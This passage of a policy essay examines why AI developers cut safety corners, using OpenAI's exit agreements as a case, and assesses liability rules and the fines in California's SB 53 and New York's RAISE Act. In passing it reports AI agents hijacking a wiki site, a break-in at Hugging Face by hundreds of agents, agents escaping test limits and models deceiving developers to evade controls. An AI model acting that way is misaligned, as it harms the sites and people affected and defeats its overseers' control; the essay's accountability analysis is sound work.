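Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI rested on a similar hope that removing the right person would solve the problem. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described the central question as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control, and said neither side had offered a reassuring answer. A new chief executive at OpenAI would inherit the same investors, rivals and launch dates. If the company's safety decisions changed while those pressures stayed the same, that would be much better evidence about Altman's influence than anything his colleagues said in court. His removal in 2023 lasted less than a week, which was too short to show whether those decisions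 would change without him.

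## Telling the explanations apart

A lasting change of chief executive would test the malice explanation, and other events would test the other explanations. Each prediction in the table assumes that one explanation is the main cause and that nothing else changes.

| Main cause | A new leader takes over | Rivals slow down | Staff move to another company | Someone refutes the justification | Secrecy |
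|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive pressure | Little change | Conduct improves | They adapt to the new employer's rewards | Little change | They hide the conduct if discovery would be costly |
| Learning from colleagues | Little change at first | Little change | They bring their habits along | Little change unless close colleagues are persuaded | Colleagues know, outsiders do not |
| Rationalization | Little change if the new leader accepts the excuse | Improves only if the excuse was about rivals | They keep the excuse if it suits the new job | Conduct improves | They describe the conduct vaguely |
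| Normalization | Improves if the new leader is an outsider who questions old exceptions | Little change | They notice exceptions that their new colleagues overlook | Little change, because nobody needed a justification | They record the conduct openly |
| Individual malice | Conduct improves | Little change | The trouble follows the person | The person finds another excuse | They hide the conduct from anyone who could stop it |

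Replacing the leader is an imperfect test, because boards often replace leaders after a scandal and make other reforms at the same time. Suppose a developer made ten exceptions to its safety framework in the year before it changed its chief executive and four in the year after. If a similar developer that kept its leader went from ten to eight over the same period, the change of leader might account for about four of the first developer's drop of six. Researchers would then have to check whether the new chief executive had also changed bonuses or launch targets. If so, the improvement would fit incentive pressure as well as malice.

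If rivals slowed down, a developer would face less pressure, but it could also lose the excuse that a careless competitor is about to launch. To separate pressure from rationalization, researchers could look for a rival that became more careful without slowing down, for instance by hiring more testers. The developer would then lose the excuse but still face the commercial threat, so if it kept cutting its own tests, it would probably be responding to the threat.

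When people carry bad habits from one company to another, either learning or malice could explain it. If they learned the habits from careless colleagues, those who worked with such colleagues longest should behave worst at the next company. If the cause is their own malicious character, they should already have behaved badly before they met those colleagues.

### The exit agreements at OpenAI

The exit agreements that OpenAI gave departing staff are a good case for these tests because journalists obtained the documents and the company explained itself in public. The agreements could also have kept outsiders from learning about dangerous decisions. On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that they banned former employees from ever criticising OpenAI. In the passage Willison quotes, Piper wrote that former employees could not even acknowledge the ban. Anyone who refused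 to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, meaning the shares they had already earned.

Altman apologised the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019. He said his team had noticed it about a month earlier and that he was to blame for the delay.

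Piper's second report for Vox (2024) included documents signed by OpenAI executives. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed a letter requiring departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement containing the ban. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated April 10, 2023, of the company that held the staff's equity. These also contained the 60-day rule, and they let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's equity to zero and decide who could take part in share sales. Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

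OpenAI soon gave way, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It removed the ban from its standard exit papers, promised not to cancel vested equity and released most former employees from the ban, keeping it only where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from soon afterwards, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly reported being released, though others may also have been released. One former employee replied that OpenAI's email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and that they had asked permission before saying anything.

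By July 2024, whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask for the revised agreements and the number of employees who had asked to disclose information to federal authorities.

In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, declared in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practice. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that OpenAI did not comment directly on this allegation. Markov worked for a competitor, but he said that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won.

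### Who knew, who wrote the terms and how common they were

If OpenAI's leaders had set out to intimidate critics, at least one of them would have known about the threat to equity and wanted it. Incentive pressure also implies that someone knew, perhaps an executive protecting the company's reputation before a share sale. If lawyers had learned to use such terms in earlier jobs, they would have known the terms well, but the executives might never have discussed them. Under normalization, many people would have handled the papers and gradually stopped noticing anything odd. Under rationalization, those who knew would have felt uneasy but had a justification ready.

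The signatures show that four executives had the chance to know about the clauses, but not that all four had read them, since executives often sign long documents that lawyers have prepared. Failure to notice is a less believable explanation for the letter, where the requirement was in plain language.

Among lower-level staff, the threat seems to have been routine. One OpenAI representative told a departing employee that the risk to equity was "true for everyone" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Learning and normalization both predict this attitude. They fit less well with OpenAI's response to another employee, who refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and instead told him that he would be unable to sell it. Someone had to choose this new threat, even though his objection should have made anyone following a routine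 reconsider. Vox could not establish who had authorised the new threat. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

The published documents show who signed the terms but not who wrote them. A person who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was a nonprofit and gave its staff no shares, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that their exit agreement had contained the ban but no threat to equity. The ban therefore predates any share price to protect, which counts slightly against financial pressure as its cause, although a nonprofit also depends on donors and its reputation. Early drafts of the terms would be better evidence. Wording copied from another company's contract would favour learning, while an executive's instruction to add the threat would favour pressure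 or malice.

A cause shared by the whole industry should produce similar terms at several developers, while the character of one company's leaders should affect only that company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that his company had routinely included a ban on disparagement in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied the ban to vested equity. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Another participant in the discussion replied that the agreements they had seen clearly forbade any mention of the ban. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat to equity was "egregious and unusual".

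The ban on criticism thus looks like a legal custom that at least two developers followed, as the learning explanation predicts. The threat to equity seems to need a cause specific to OpenAI, such as a decision by one executive or lawyer. But secrecy weakens the comparison, because anyone another company threatened in the same way might not have been free to say so.

Learning and bad character can also work together. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified in 2026 that the board had heard of others "copying" what she described as Altman's dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman denies being dishonest. If McCauley is right, others learned dishonesty from Altman, and replacing him might not be enough to end it.

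If leaders had a lasting wish to silence critics, we would expect them to have found other ways to do so after 2024. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 allege something like this. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) cites a report that at least some of the information OpenAI accuses them of mishandling concerned its infrastructure's architecture, which any company would have ordinary reasons to protect. Without knowing what the researchers shared and with whom, outsiders cannot use the dismissals to choose between the explanations.

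### Evidence that every explanation predicts

OpenAI's apology and quick reversal are also weak evidence about the cause. A dishonest executive would drop the threat once the public knew about it, and so would an honest one who had only just found out. We can make this exact with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Each explanation's revised probability is its starting probability times the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, divided by the sum of these products for all the explanations.

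The following numbers and email are illustrative. In the email, a company lawyer warns an executive that the threat to equity is improper, and the executive tells the lawyer to keep the threat and not to inform the board.

| Main cause | Starting probability | Chance of a reversal | Probability after the reversal | Chance of such an email | Probability after the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive pressure | 30% | 90% | 30% | 10% | 29% |
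| Learning from colleagues | 20% | 90% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Rationalization | 20% | 90% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Normalization | 20% | 90% | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| Individual malice | 10% | 90% | 10% | 40% | 39% |

The reversal doesn't change the probability of any of the five explanations. For malice, the calculation is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and dividing that by the total for all five explanations, 0.90, gives 10 percent again. Ten more facts of the same kind would leave it there, however damning they might seem together. The email raises the probability of malice to 39 percent (0.04 ÷ 0.102) and nearly rules out normalization. It hardly changes the probability of incentive pressure, because an executive desperate to protect a share sale might also have written it.

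Altman's signature is stronger evidence than the reversal but much weaker than the email, because chief executives routinely sign incorporation documents. If we expect to find the signature in 95 percent of cases of malice and 70 percent of all others, finding it raises the probability of malice from 10 percent to only about 13 percent. The signature matters more for the narrower question of whether Altman was right to say that he had not known about the clauses, though that also depends on whether he had read them.

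### How much people and workplaces matter in general

The starting probabilities in such a calculation should come from research on other companies, not from a reader's opinion of OpenAI. *Bad apples, bad cases, and bad barrels*, a 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Klebe Treviño, is the best-known summary of that research. It pools the results of more than 30 years of studies on unethical choices in organisations. The apples are the people who choose, the cases are the issues they face, and the barrels are their workplaces.

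All three mattered. People who were more willing to manipulate others made more unethical choices, as did those who thought right and wrong depend on the situation. The correlations between personal traits like these and unethical choices were mostly between about 0.1 and 0.3. A correlation of 0.2 means a trait accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in people's choices (0.2² = 0.04), so a personality test could not pick out future offenders. People behaved better when the possible harm was serious, likely or close to them.

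People made more unethical choices in workplaces where everyone looked after their own interests, and fewer in workplaces that stressed rules or concern for others. These effects were about as large as the personal ones. Having a code of conduct made no detectable difference once Kish-Gephart and colleagues allowed for other features of the workplace, but enforcing the code was linked to clearly better behaviour. If the same is true of AI developers, publishing a safety framework will do little to improve their conduct unless someone enforces it.

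These results are evidence against assigning nearly all the initial probability to either character or circumstances. They do not provide exact starting values, because a correlation does not measure the share of cases that a factor caused. Many of the studies asked people what they intended to do, although several factors predicted behaviour better than they predicted intentions. The studies also mostly covered choices by individuals, often minor ones, whereas many people take part in an AI developer's decision to launch a model.

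### The fraud triangle and convenience theory

If people, issues and workplaces all matter, a theory that combines the explanations might do better than any one of them. Under a strict reading of the fraud triangle, every fraud requires pressure, opportunity and rationalization, so a company could prevent a fraud by removing any one of them. Suppose a manager has a 50 percent chance of being under enough pressure, a 40 percent chance of having an opportunity and a 50 percent chance of accepting an excuse. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 10 percent (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5).

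The strict version is testable, because a single fraud by someone who felt no need for an excuse would refute it. The street criminals who told Topalli that they felt no guilt come close to such a case, though they were not corporate offenders. A looser version, in which the three conditions only make fraud more likely, is less likely to be wrong but rules out much less.

The Norwegian criminologist Petter Gottschalk developed convenience theory as an alternative. It has three similar parts, namely a motive, an opportunity and a willingness to offend. Gottschalk and Hamerton (2024), in *Characteristics of Crime Convenience*, describe three differences from the fraud triangle:

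- Convenience is relative. Offenders have lawful ways to reach the same goal, and they break the law because it seems to take less time, effort or discomfort.
- The opportunity comes from a privileged position, in which people trust the offender and few check what the offender does.
- Offenders can enlarge their opportunity over time by gathering decision rights, controlling information or discouraging dissent.

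Convenience theory draws attention to OpenAI's alternatives to the exit agreements. A company can lawfully offer departing employees extra money for their silence. At a hypothetical $50,000 each, 500 signatures would cost $25 million, whereas threatening to take back equity that people had already earned cost nothing. The theory can also explain the clauses giving OpenAI wide discretion over former employees' shares, because they increased its opportunities to apply pressure later.

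An obvious objection to Gottschalk and Hamerton's theory is that it includes too much to predict anything. It counts both greed and the fear of bankruptcy as motives, and it places high status, weak oversight and a corrupt market under opportunity. We can always say that a manager broke a rule because breaking it was convenient, or followed it because obeying was easier. The fraud triangle has the same weakness when applied loosely, since almost any scandal, including the exit agreements, involves some pressure, opportunity and excuse.

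Supporters can reply that convenience can be measured in advance. Gottschalk and Hamerton cite a survey scale that asks people how strongly they want to minimize the time and effort they spend on a task, and they expect those with high scores to turn to illegal means sooner. The theory also predicts that making the lawful option easier will reduce offending even if nobody's goals, excuses or access change. A developer could test this by keeping outside testers on call so that promised tests could begin the same day. If managers then skipped fewer tests, that would support the theory, although strain theorists could also claim the result because faster testing blocks fewer goals.

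A combined theory is more informative if it specifies which of its parts are indispensable. Lord and Levi ask researchers to separate the necessary conditions of an offence from the contingent ones, which contribute in some cases but not others. OpenAI's control over its employees' shares was a necessary condition for this threat, as the 2017 agreement illustrates. A nervous executive or a lawyer's old template was at most a contingent one. A regulator can use this distinction to identify which condition to remove, even if nobody ever learns whose idea the threat was.

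### The limits of the evidence from AI developers

There are so few frontier developers that a coincidence can look like a cause. Suppose two of five developers hide a dangerous test result, and researchers compare all five on 20 features, such as having a founder in charge or depending on outside investors. If each feature is true of exactly two developers, about two of the 20 features will match the offenders by chance, because there are ten possible pairs of developers. Studying many decisions inside each company would help, but only the companies have the records.

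Companies also control much of what outsiders learn about their failures. Nolan reports that OpenAI knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed this only after independent researchers had revealed it. The company has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure. In the week of the three dismissals, it said that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to activity by misaligned agents. A count of known incidents made a month earlier would have been far too low, and the companies that look worst may be those that disclose most.

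Criminologists have the same trouble with other industries. Pontell and Geis (2007), in *International Handbook of White-Collar and Corporate Crime*, point out that no official body systematically counts white-collar crimes, and that executives' lawyers usually keep researchers away from their clients. They recommend trials as a neglected source, because researchers can hear the people involved and read the transcripts. Musk's lawsuit put OpenAI's leaders under oath, but lawyers chose the questions to win a case about the company's nonprofit mission, not to find out why it took risks.

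Much of the remaining testimony comes from people who left, and the exit agreements affected which of them could speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, who did not sign, became one of OpenAI's best-known critics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes his accusation that the company was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence. Former employees with a higher opinion of the company had less reason to refuse to sign. The public record before May 2024 may therefore contain too few critics, and those who did speak may have been unusually determined.

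Removing the ban did not solve this problem. One former employee who had signed wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they had assumed the ban did not cover reasonable criticism. They thought confidentiality agreements and AI companies' informal power, such as the ability to make life harder for a critic's former colleagues, did more to keep people quiet. The law offers limited help. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, wrote on X that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or complain internally, but not those who go to private groups or the press.

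Finally, almost every case that researchers can study came to light because something went wrong. Nolan (2025) reported that "The OpenAI Files", a dossier compiled by two nonprofit watchdogs, draws on legal documents, media coverage and insiders' accounts to question OpenAI's commitment to safety. Such a collection is a useful guide to allegations, but it cannot show what causes misconduct without comparable records of decisions that went well. If managers had shortened the tests before eight of ten harmful launches, but also before 80 of 100 harmless ones, the pattern would not be evidence that short tests lead to harm.

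## What each explanation implies for liability and penalties

Lawmakers have to choose penalties before anyone can prove which explanation of a company's conduct is right, and a penalty that works against one cause may do nothing about another.

If incentive pressure is the main cause of risky conduct, the company should pay for the harm it can expect to cause. Skipping a safety test would then cost it money as well as saving time, so its managers would have a reason to run the test whatever their character or beliefs.

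If the cause is malice, fining the company leaves the person responsible unpunished and free to do the same elsewhere. Personal fines, prison and bans from senior office fit better, with heavier penalties for people who acted knowingly than for those who were careless. But bans only remove people who have already been caught, and most new misconduct among US financial advisers came from people with clean records.

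Learning from colleagues and normalization both make personal penalties less useful, because the threat of punishment will not deter an engineer who thinks she is following normal practice. Liability for a defective system, or for failing to prevent harm, gives the company's leaders a reason to look for bad habits that their staff no longer notice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites an American case from 1932 about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the tugboat's owner still breached the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of one. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend a careless habit by showing that its rivals shared it.

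Rationalization calls for clear rules and public condemnation, which make excuses harder to believe. Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, draw on psychological research to argue that people can break a law for their own benefit without feeling guilty. A law prevents this when it is prominent at the moment of choice and outweighs the justifications for ignoring it. A manager whose company promises only "appropriate testing" can easily tell herself she has done enough. A rule that two outside testers must sign a report before launch leaves her much less room for excuses.

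### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The following duties come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act before it took effect.

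| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework | Publish it, comply with it and review it every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The same |
| Critical safety incident | Report it within 15 days of discovering it | Report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred |
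| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | The same |
| Catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months | The same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the fines in the table apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines, and neither law sets a fine for the executive who made the decision.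 The fines therefore pose little personal risk to a dishonest executive, which is a weakness if malice is the main cause.

The laws do more to address rationalization, though not as much as they could. Each company writes its own framework, and since it can now be fined for breaking a promise, it has a new incentive to promise less. But the duty to publish reasons for any material change creates a dated record, which outsiders can later use to check whether the company applied the same reason when doing so was against its interests.

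The duty to report incidents is narrow. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth occurs when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

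These definitions might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites a Lawfare analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report it. If so, a company could follow the law and still not disclose the kind of near miss that regulators could learn the most from.

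### When a fine is large enough to deter

A penalty deters a company that weighs costs against benefits only if it meets this condition:

**probability of the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the rule**

Corporate offenders generally face a low risk of detection, and fines are often smaller than the harm done (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*).

The RAISE Act's fine for a first violation is a good test of the condition. Imagine a developer with annualized revenue of about $50 billion whose framework promises a safety test that would delay a launch by two weeks. The calculation needs three assumptions, all illustrative:

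- The new model will raise the company's revenue by 5 percent, or $2.5 billion a year.
- The company keeps 40 percent of this after paying the costs of running the model.
- If the company skips the test, New York has a 50 percent chance of finding out and winning the maximum fine of $1 million.

The model would then bring in about $6.8 million a day, of which the company would keep about $2.7 million. By skipping the test, the company would keep an extra $38 million over two weeks, about 77 times the expected fine of $0.5 million. Even a guaranteed fine of $1 million would equal only what the company keeps in about nine hours.

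| Change to the assumptions | Gain from skipping the test | Expected fine | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $38 million | $0.5 million | $77 million |
| The fine is certain | $38 million | $1 million | $38 million |
| It is a later violation, with a $3 million fine | $38 million | $1.5 million | $77 million |
| The model adds only 0.5 percent to revenue | $3.8 million | $0.5 million | $7.7 million |
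| The test takes only one day | $2.7 million | $0.5 million | $5.5 million |
| The model adds 0.5 percent and the test takes one day | $0.27 million | $0.5 million | $0.55 million |

The fine deters only in the last row. The law might therefore discourage a company from skipping a quick check on a minor update, but not from cutting short a long test of a major model.

Legislators in both states considered higher fines. California's legislators cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes similar cuts in New York, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Under the first set of assumptions, even the old $30 million fine would have been too low to deter violations.

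The result also depends on how a court counts violations. If each day of the two weeks counted separately, the maximum penalty would be $1 million plus 13 fines of $3 million, or $40 million. If the company were certain to pay that, the penalty would slightly exceed the gain, but the RAISE Act does not specify whether each day counts as a separate violation.

Discovery can also cost a company much more than the fine. Losing customers worth 0.2 percent of a year's revenue would cost it $100 million. With a 50 percent chance of discovery, the expected cost would rise to about $50 million, which is enough to deter. Simpson and colleagues point out that reputational damage can be a powerful deterrent for publicly traded companies. These laws may therefore affect a rich developer mainly by exposing its conduct.

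All these figures are based on the assumption that managers compare gains and losses. Arlen and Kornhauser argue that people usually decide quickly and intuitively instead. A staff member who has come to see a skipped check as routine will not compare gains and losses, so raising the fine to $77 million would affect her only if it led someone above her to change the routine.

### Holding a company responsible for what its people do

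A company can commit a crime only if the law treats somebody's conduct as the company's own. Under the US federal doctrine of *respondeat superior*, a company is guilty of almost any crime that an employee commits in the course of the job, provided that the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. Arlen and Kornhauser note that this applies even if the company had forbidden the act and had an effective programme for preventing it. Many US states and other countries convict a company only if its board or senior managers authorised the crime or recklessly tolerated it. Italy convicts only companies that lacked an effective prevention programme.

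Thomas argues in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* that the federal rule is both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because it can make a company guilty of a rogue employee's crime that managers had worked hard to prevent. In one case, a court upheld a company's fraud conviction even though its employee had embezzled from it.

Thomas considers the rule's narrowness the more serious problem. A company is guilty only if one person committed every element of the crime, but large organisations are designed to divide work among many people. Suppose it were a crime to resume a test while knowing that the AI agents in it had escaped their limits twice. One team sees the first escape, another team sees the second, and a manager who has heard of neither restarts the test. Nobody has committed the crime, so the company isn't guilty, even though its employees together knew about both escapes.

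The more widely a company spreads its wrongdoing, the harder it is to convict under this rule. Yet Thomas cites research showing that people blame an organisation most readily when they cannot trace the wrong to particular individuals. Prosecutors can decline to bring unfair cases under a rule that is too broad, but they cannot extend one that is too narrow. Thomas also thinks the rule helps explain why prosecutors mostly pursue very small firms. If so, it is badly suited to frontier developers whose failures come from normalization or from information scattered across teams.

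Slabe mentions that Australia has experimented with another approach, locating fault in a company's culture. The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant has developed a related idea called "systems intentionality", in which a company's systems, policies and settled practices reveal what it intends. For example, if a bank's software charges fees to customers who have died, the first few charges may be a mistake. If the bank learns of them and leaves the software running, a court could conclude that the bank intends to charge dead customers, even if no single manager decided to.

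Under this approach, a court could examine how an AI developer usually handles failed tests without having to find a guilty individual. That suits misconduct explained by normalization or by learning from colleagues. It works less well for a single lapse, because one bad decision is weak evidence of a settled practice. A developer that changes its procedures every few months could also argue that it had no settled practice.

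### Why punish both the company and the individual?

Arlen and Kornhauser argue that deterrence requires punishing both the company and its staff. Companies control many of the conditions in which their employees decide whether to break a rule, including deadlines, targets, discipline and how well staff understand the law. Improving these conditions is expensive, and companies often profit from their employees' offences, so they will not reliably make the effort unless the law removes the expected profit.

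A fine on the company leaves employees with their own reasons to break the law, such as a bonus or a promotion. Arlen and Kornhauser therefore want individuals to face heavy penalties and a substantial risk of conviction. Since a company can usually find out who was responsible more easily than a prosecutor can, they would design corporate liability to encourage companies to investigate, report their own misconduct and cooperate fully.

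This proposal fits several of the explanations because it removes the financial incentive, makes excuses harder to believe and reaches malicious individuals. It is weaker against normalization, because Arlen and Kornhauser consider only misconduct that employees commit knowingly or intentionally. Their argument does not cover an engineer who honestly regards a warning as harmless, or a manager who never received the warning.

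In *The Search for Accountability in Corporate Criminal Law*, Granik makes a moral case for punishing individuals. She argues that stricter regulation can prevent future harm but cannot hold anyone accountable for past wrongs, and that corporate offenders should not get a gentler system of justice than street criminals. She cites a 2024 US Senate bill that would imprison executives for up to six years if they looted a hospital or nursing home and a patient died as a result. The bill was still in committee in early 2025. A similar law for AI would need to define the forbidden conduct just as precisely, because "endangering the public" could describe almost any launch.

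### What has deterred companies in other industries

The broadest evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime to compare laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Only the combinations consistently deterred both individuals and companies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and the results varied between types of study. Schell-Busey and colleagues suggest that consistent inspections with some cooperation or education could have a substantial effect, but they expect a mixture of measures to work best.

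The team's 2014 review gives reasons to be cautious about concluding from this that punishment does not work. It reports these average correlations for offending by companies, where a positive number means the measure was associated with less offending.

| Measure | Results combined | Average correlation | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment alone | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
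| Several measures together | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

The second correlation is statistically significant and the first is not, but they are nearly the same size and their intervals overlap heavily. There is therefore stronger evidence that combinations work than that they work much better than punishment. Both effects are also small. A correlation of 0.114 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in offending.

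Weak research methods may have exaggerated even these effects. Simpson and colleagues found that older studies and non-experimental studies usually showed more deterrence. Of the 25 average effects they calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence but only four were statistically significant. The two reviews also differ on regulatory policy, which the 2014 review found had a consistent effect only on individuals. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, has high confidence in Simpson and colleagues' review but low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues'.

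The reviewers later used their own data to show that meta-analysis is "problematic" for a subject as loosely defined as corporate crime (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018, *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*). Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) called the team "diligent and systematic", though their review recommended a strategy like his own.

The studies also tested the penalties that governments actually impose. If most of these fines are too small or too unlikely to meet the deterrence condition, we would expect them to have little effect. The reviews therefore give AI legislators good reason to doubt that small fines will work alone, but they provide much weaker evidence about a $77 million fine that a developer would probably have to pay.

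### Catastrophes, shareholders and silence

Making companies pay for harm stops working when they cannot afford to. Suppose that in the earlier example, skipping the test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, well above the $38 million gain, so a company that had to pay in full would run the test. But if it would go bankrupt after paying $30 billion, its expected payment is only $30 million, and it would gain by skipping the test. The gap between the harm and what the company could pay would be much larger for an accident that killed millions of people.

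The nuclear industry has faced this problem for decades. Kierans and colleagues explain that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiation damage at the most insurance the industry can obtain. The cap helps victims receive compensation quickly but does not limit the damage. They suggest that a similar cap could reward AI developers for accepting federal certification. This could be worthwhile if certification made accidents much less likely. Otherwise, a cap would only increase the share of the harm that developers could ignore.

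Fining companies for unsafe conduct before anyone is hurt would avoid much of the problem. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could easily pay $77 million for skipping a test. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already do this, since a company can violate them just by failing to follow its own framework, but their fines are too small.

Another objection is that fines punish shareholders, most of whom had no part in the decision. Slabe defends convicting companies partly because a conviction affects the people behind them, including shareholders whose money is at risk. Shareholders who lose money might press managers to take more care, but they have little power where a founder controls most of the votes. Even an executive who owns shares may lose little from a fine. If she owned 2 percent of the company, she would bear about $1.5 million of a $77 million fine, and would still gain overall if an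 early launch earned her a $5 million bonus. This supports Arlen and Kornhauser's case for personal penalties more than it supports abandoning fines on companies.

Liability can also discourage companies from reporting problems. If a developer expects a report to bring a fine, it may stay quiet or even avoid looking for incidents. Arlen and Kornhauser propose making reporting cheaper than hiding. Suppose a developer gains $38 million from a breach, and a regulator has a 20 percent chance of discovering it unaided. The fine is $300 million for a hidden breach and $50 million for a reported one. Hiding the breach costs an expected $60 million, so the developer does better to report it. It still loses $12 million after subtracting the fine from its gain, so it would have done better to obey the rule.

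Individuals need different treatment. An engineer who made an honest mistake will be reluctant to mention it if she could go to prison, and investigators may then lose the best account of what went wrong. Limiting personal penalties to knowing or reckless conduct would reduce this fear. It would also let some careless people escape punishment, which may be worthwhile if hidden mistakes are more dangerous than unpunished ones.

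Confidentiality can encourage reporting too. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and their annual summaries will not name the companies. But confidentiality also weakens public condemnation, the main remedy for rationalization, and protects companies from reputational damage that could matter far more than a $1 million fine. A regulator could compromise by keeping reports of near misses confidential but publicly naming companies that hid near misses.

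### A proposed crime of failing to prevent AI harm

Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, wrote his proposal in response to the Hugging Face break-in. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 AI agents had taken part. Slabe argues that a person who did the same would have committed several crimes, but that an AI system is not a legal person and has no guilty mind. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers a sensible choice for a smaller business.

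He proposes a new offence modelled on a British law of 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. His version for AI would work as follows:

1. The prosecution proves that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by law. It does not have to show that the system knew or intended anything.
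2. The prosecution proves that the company developed and deployed the system. Using it inside the company would count as deployment.
3. The company avoids conviction if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

A court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation while it built a better safety programme under supervision. These orders suit misconduct that arises from normalization or from learning from colleagues, because they change how the company works even if nobody there meant harm.

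Slabe rejects two alternatives. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat a company's AI systems like employees, so that their acts counted as the company's own. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, goes further and proposes strict-liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Under strict liability, a careful company would be as guilty as a careless one. Krook is concerned that AI agents could commit crimes for which nobody is responsible, for example by hiring people online who don't know what they are helping to do. Slabe accepts strict liability for civil compensation and for offences such as missing a reporting deadline, but thinks that for a serious crime it would weaken the stigma of conviction and discourage useful work.

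Granik cites two legal scholars who oppose all corporate criminal liability, John Hasnas and Stephen Smith, the latter of whom would replace it with more civil regulation. Civil regulation has obvious advantages for AI, because a regulator can act before an accident and does not need proof to a criminal standard. Slabe replies that civil damages only move money between two parties and do not mark the conduct as wrong. If rationalization is a major cause of risky conduct, criminal condemnation could be worth having.

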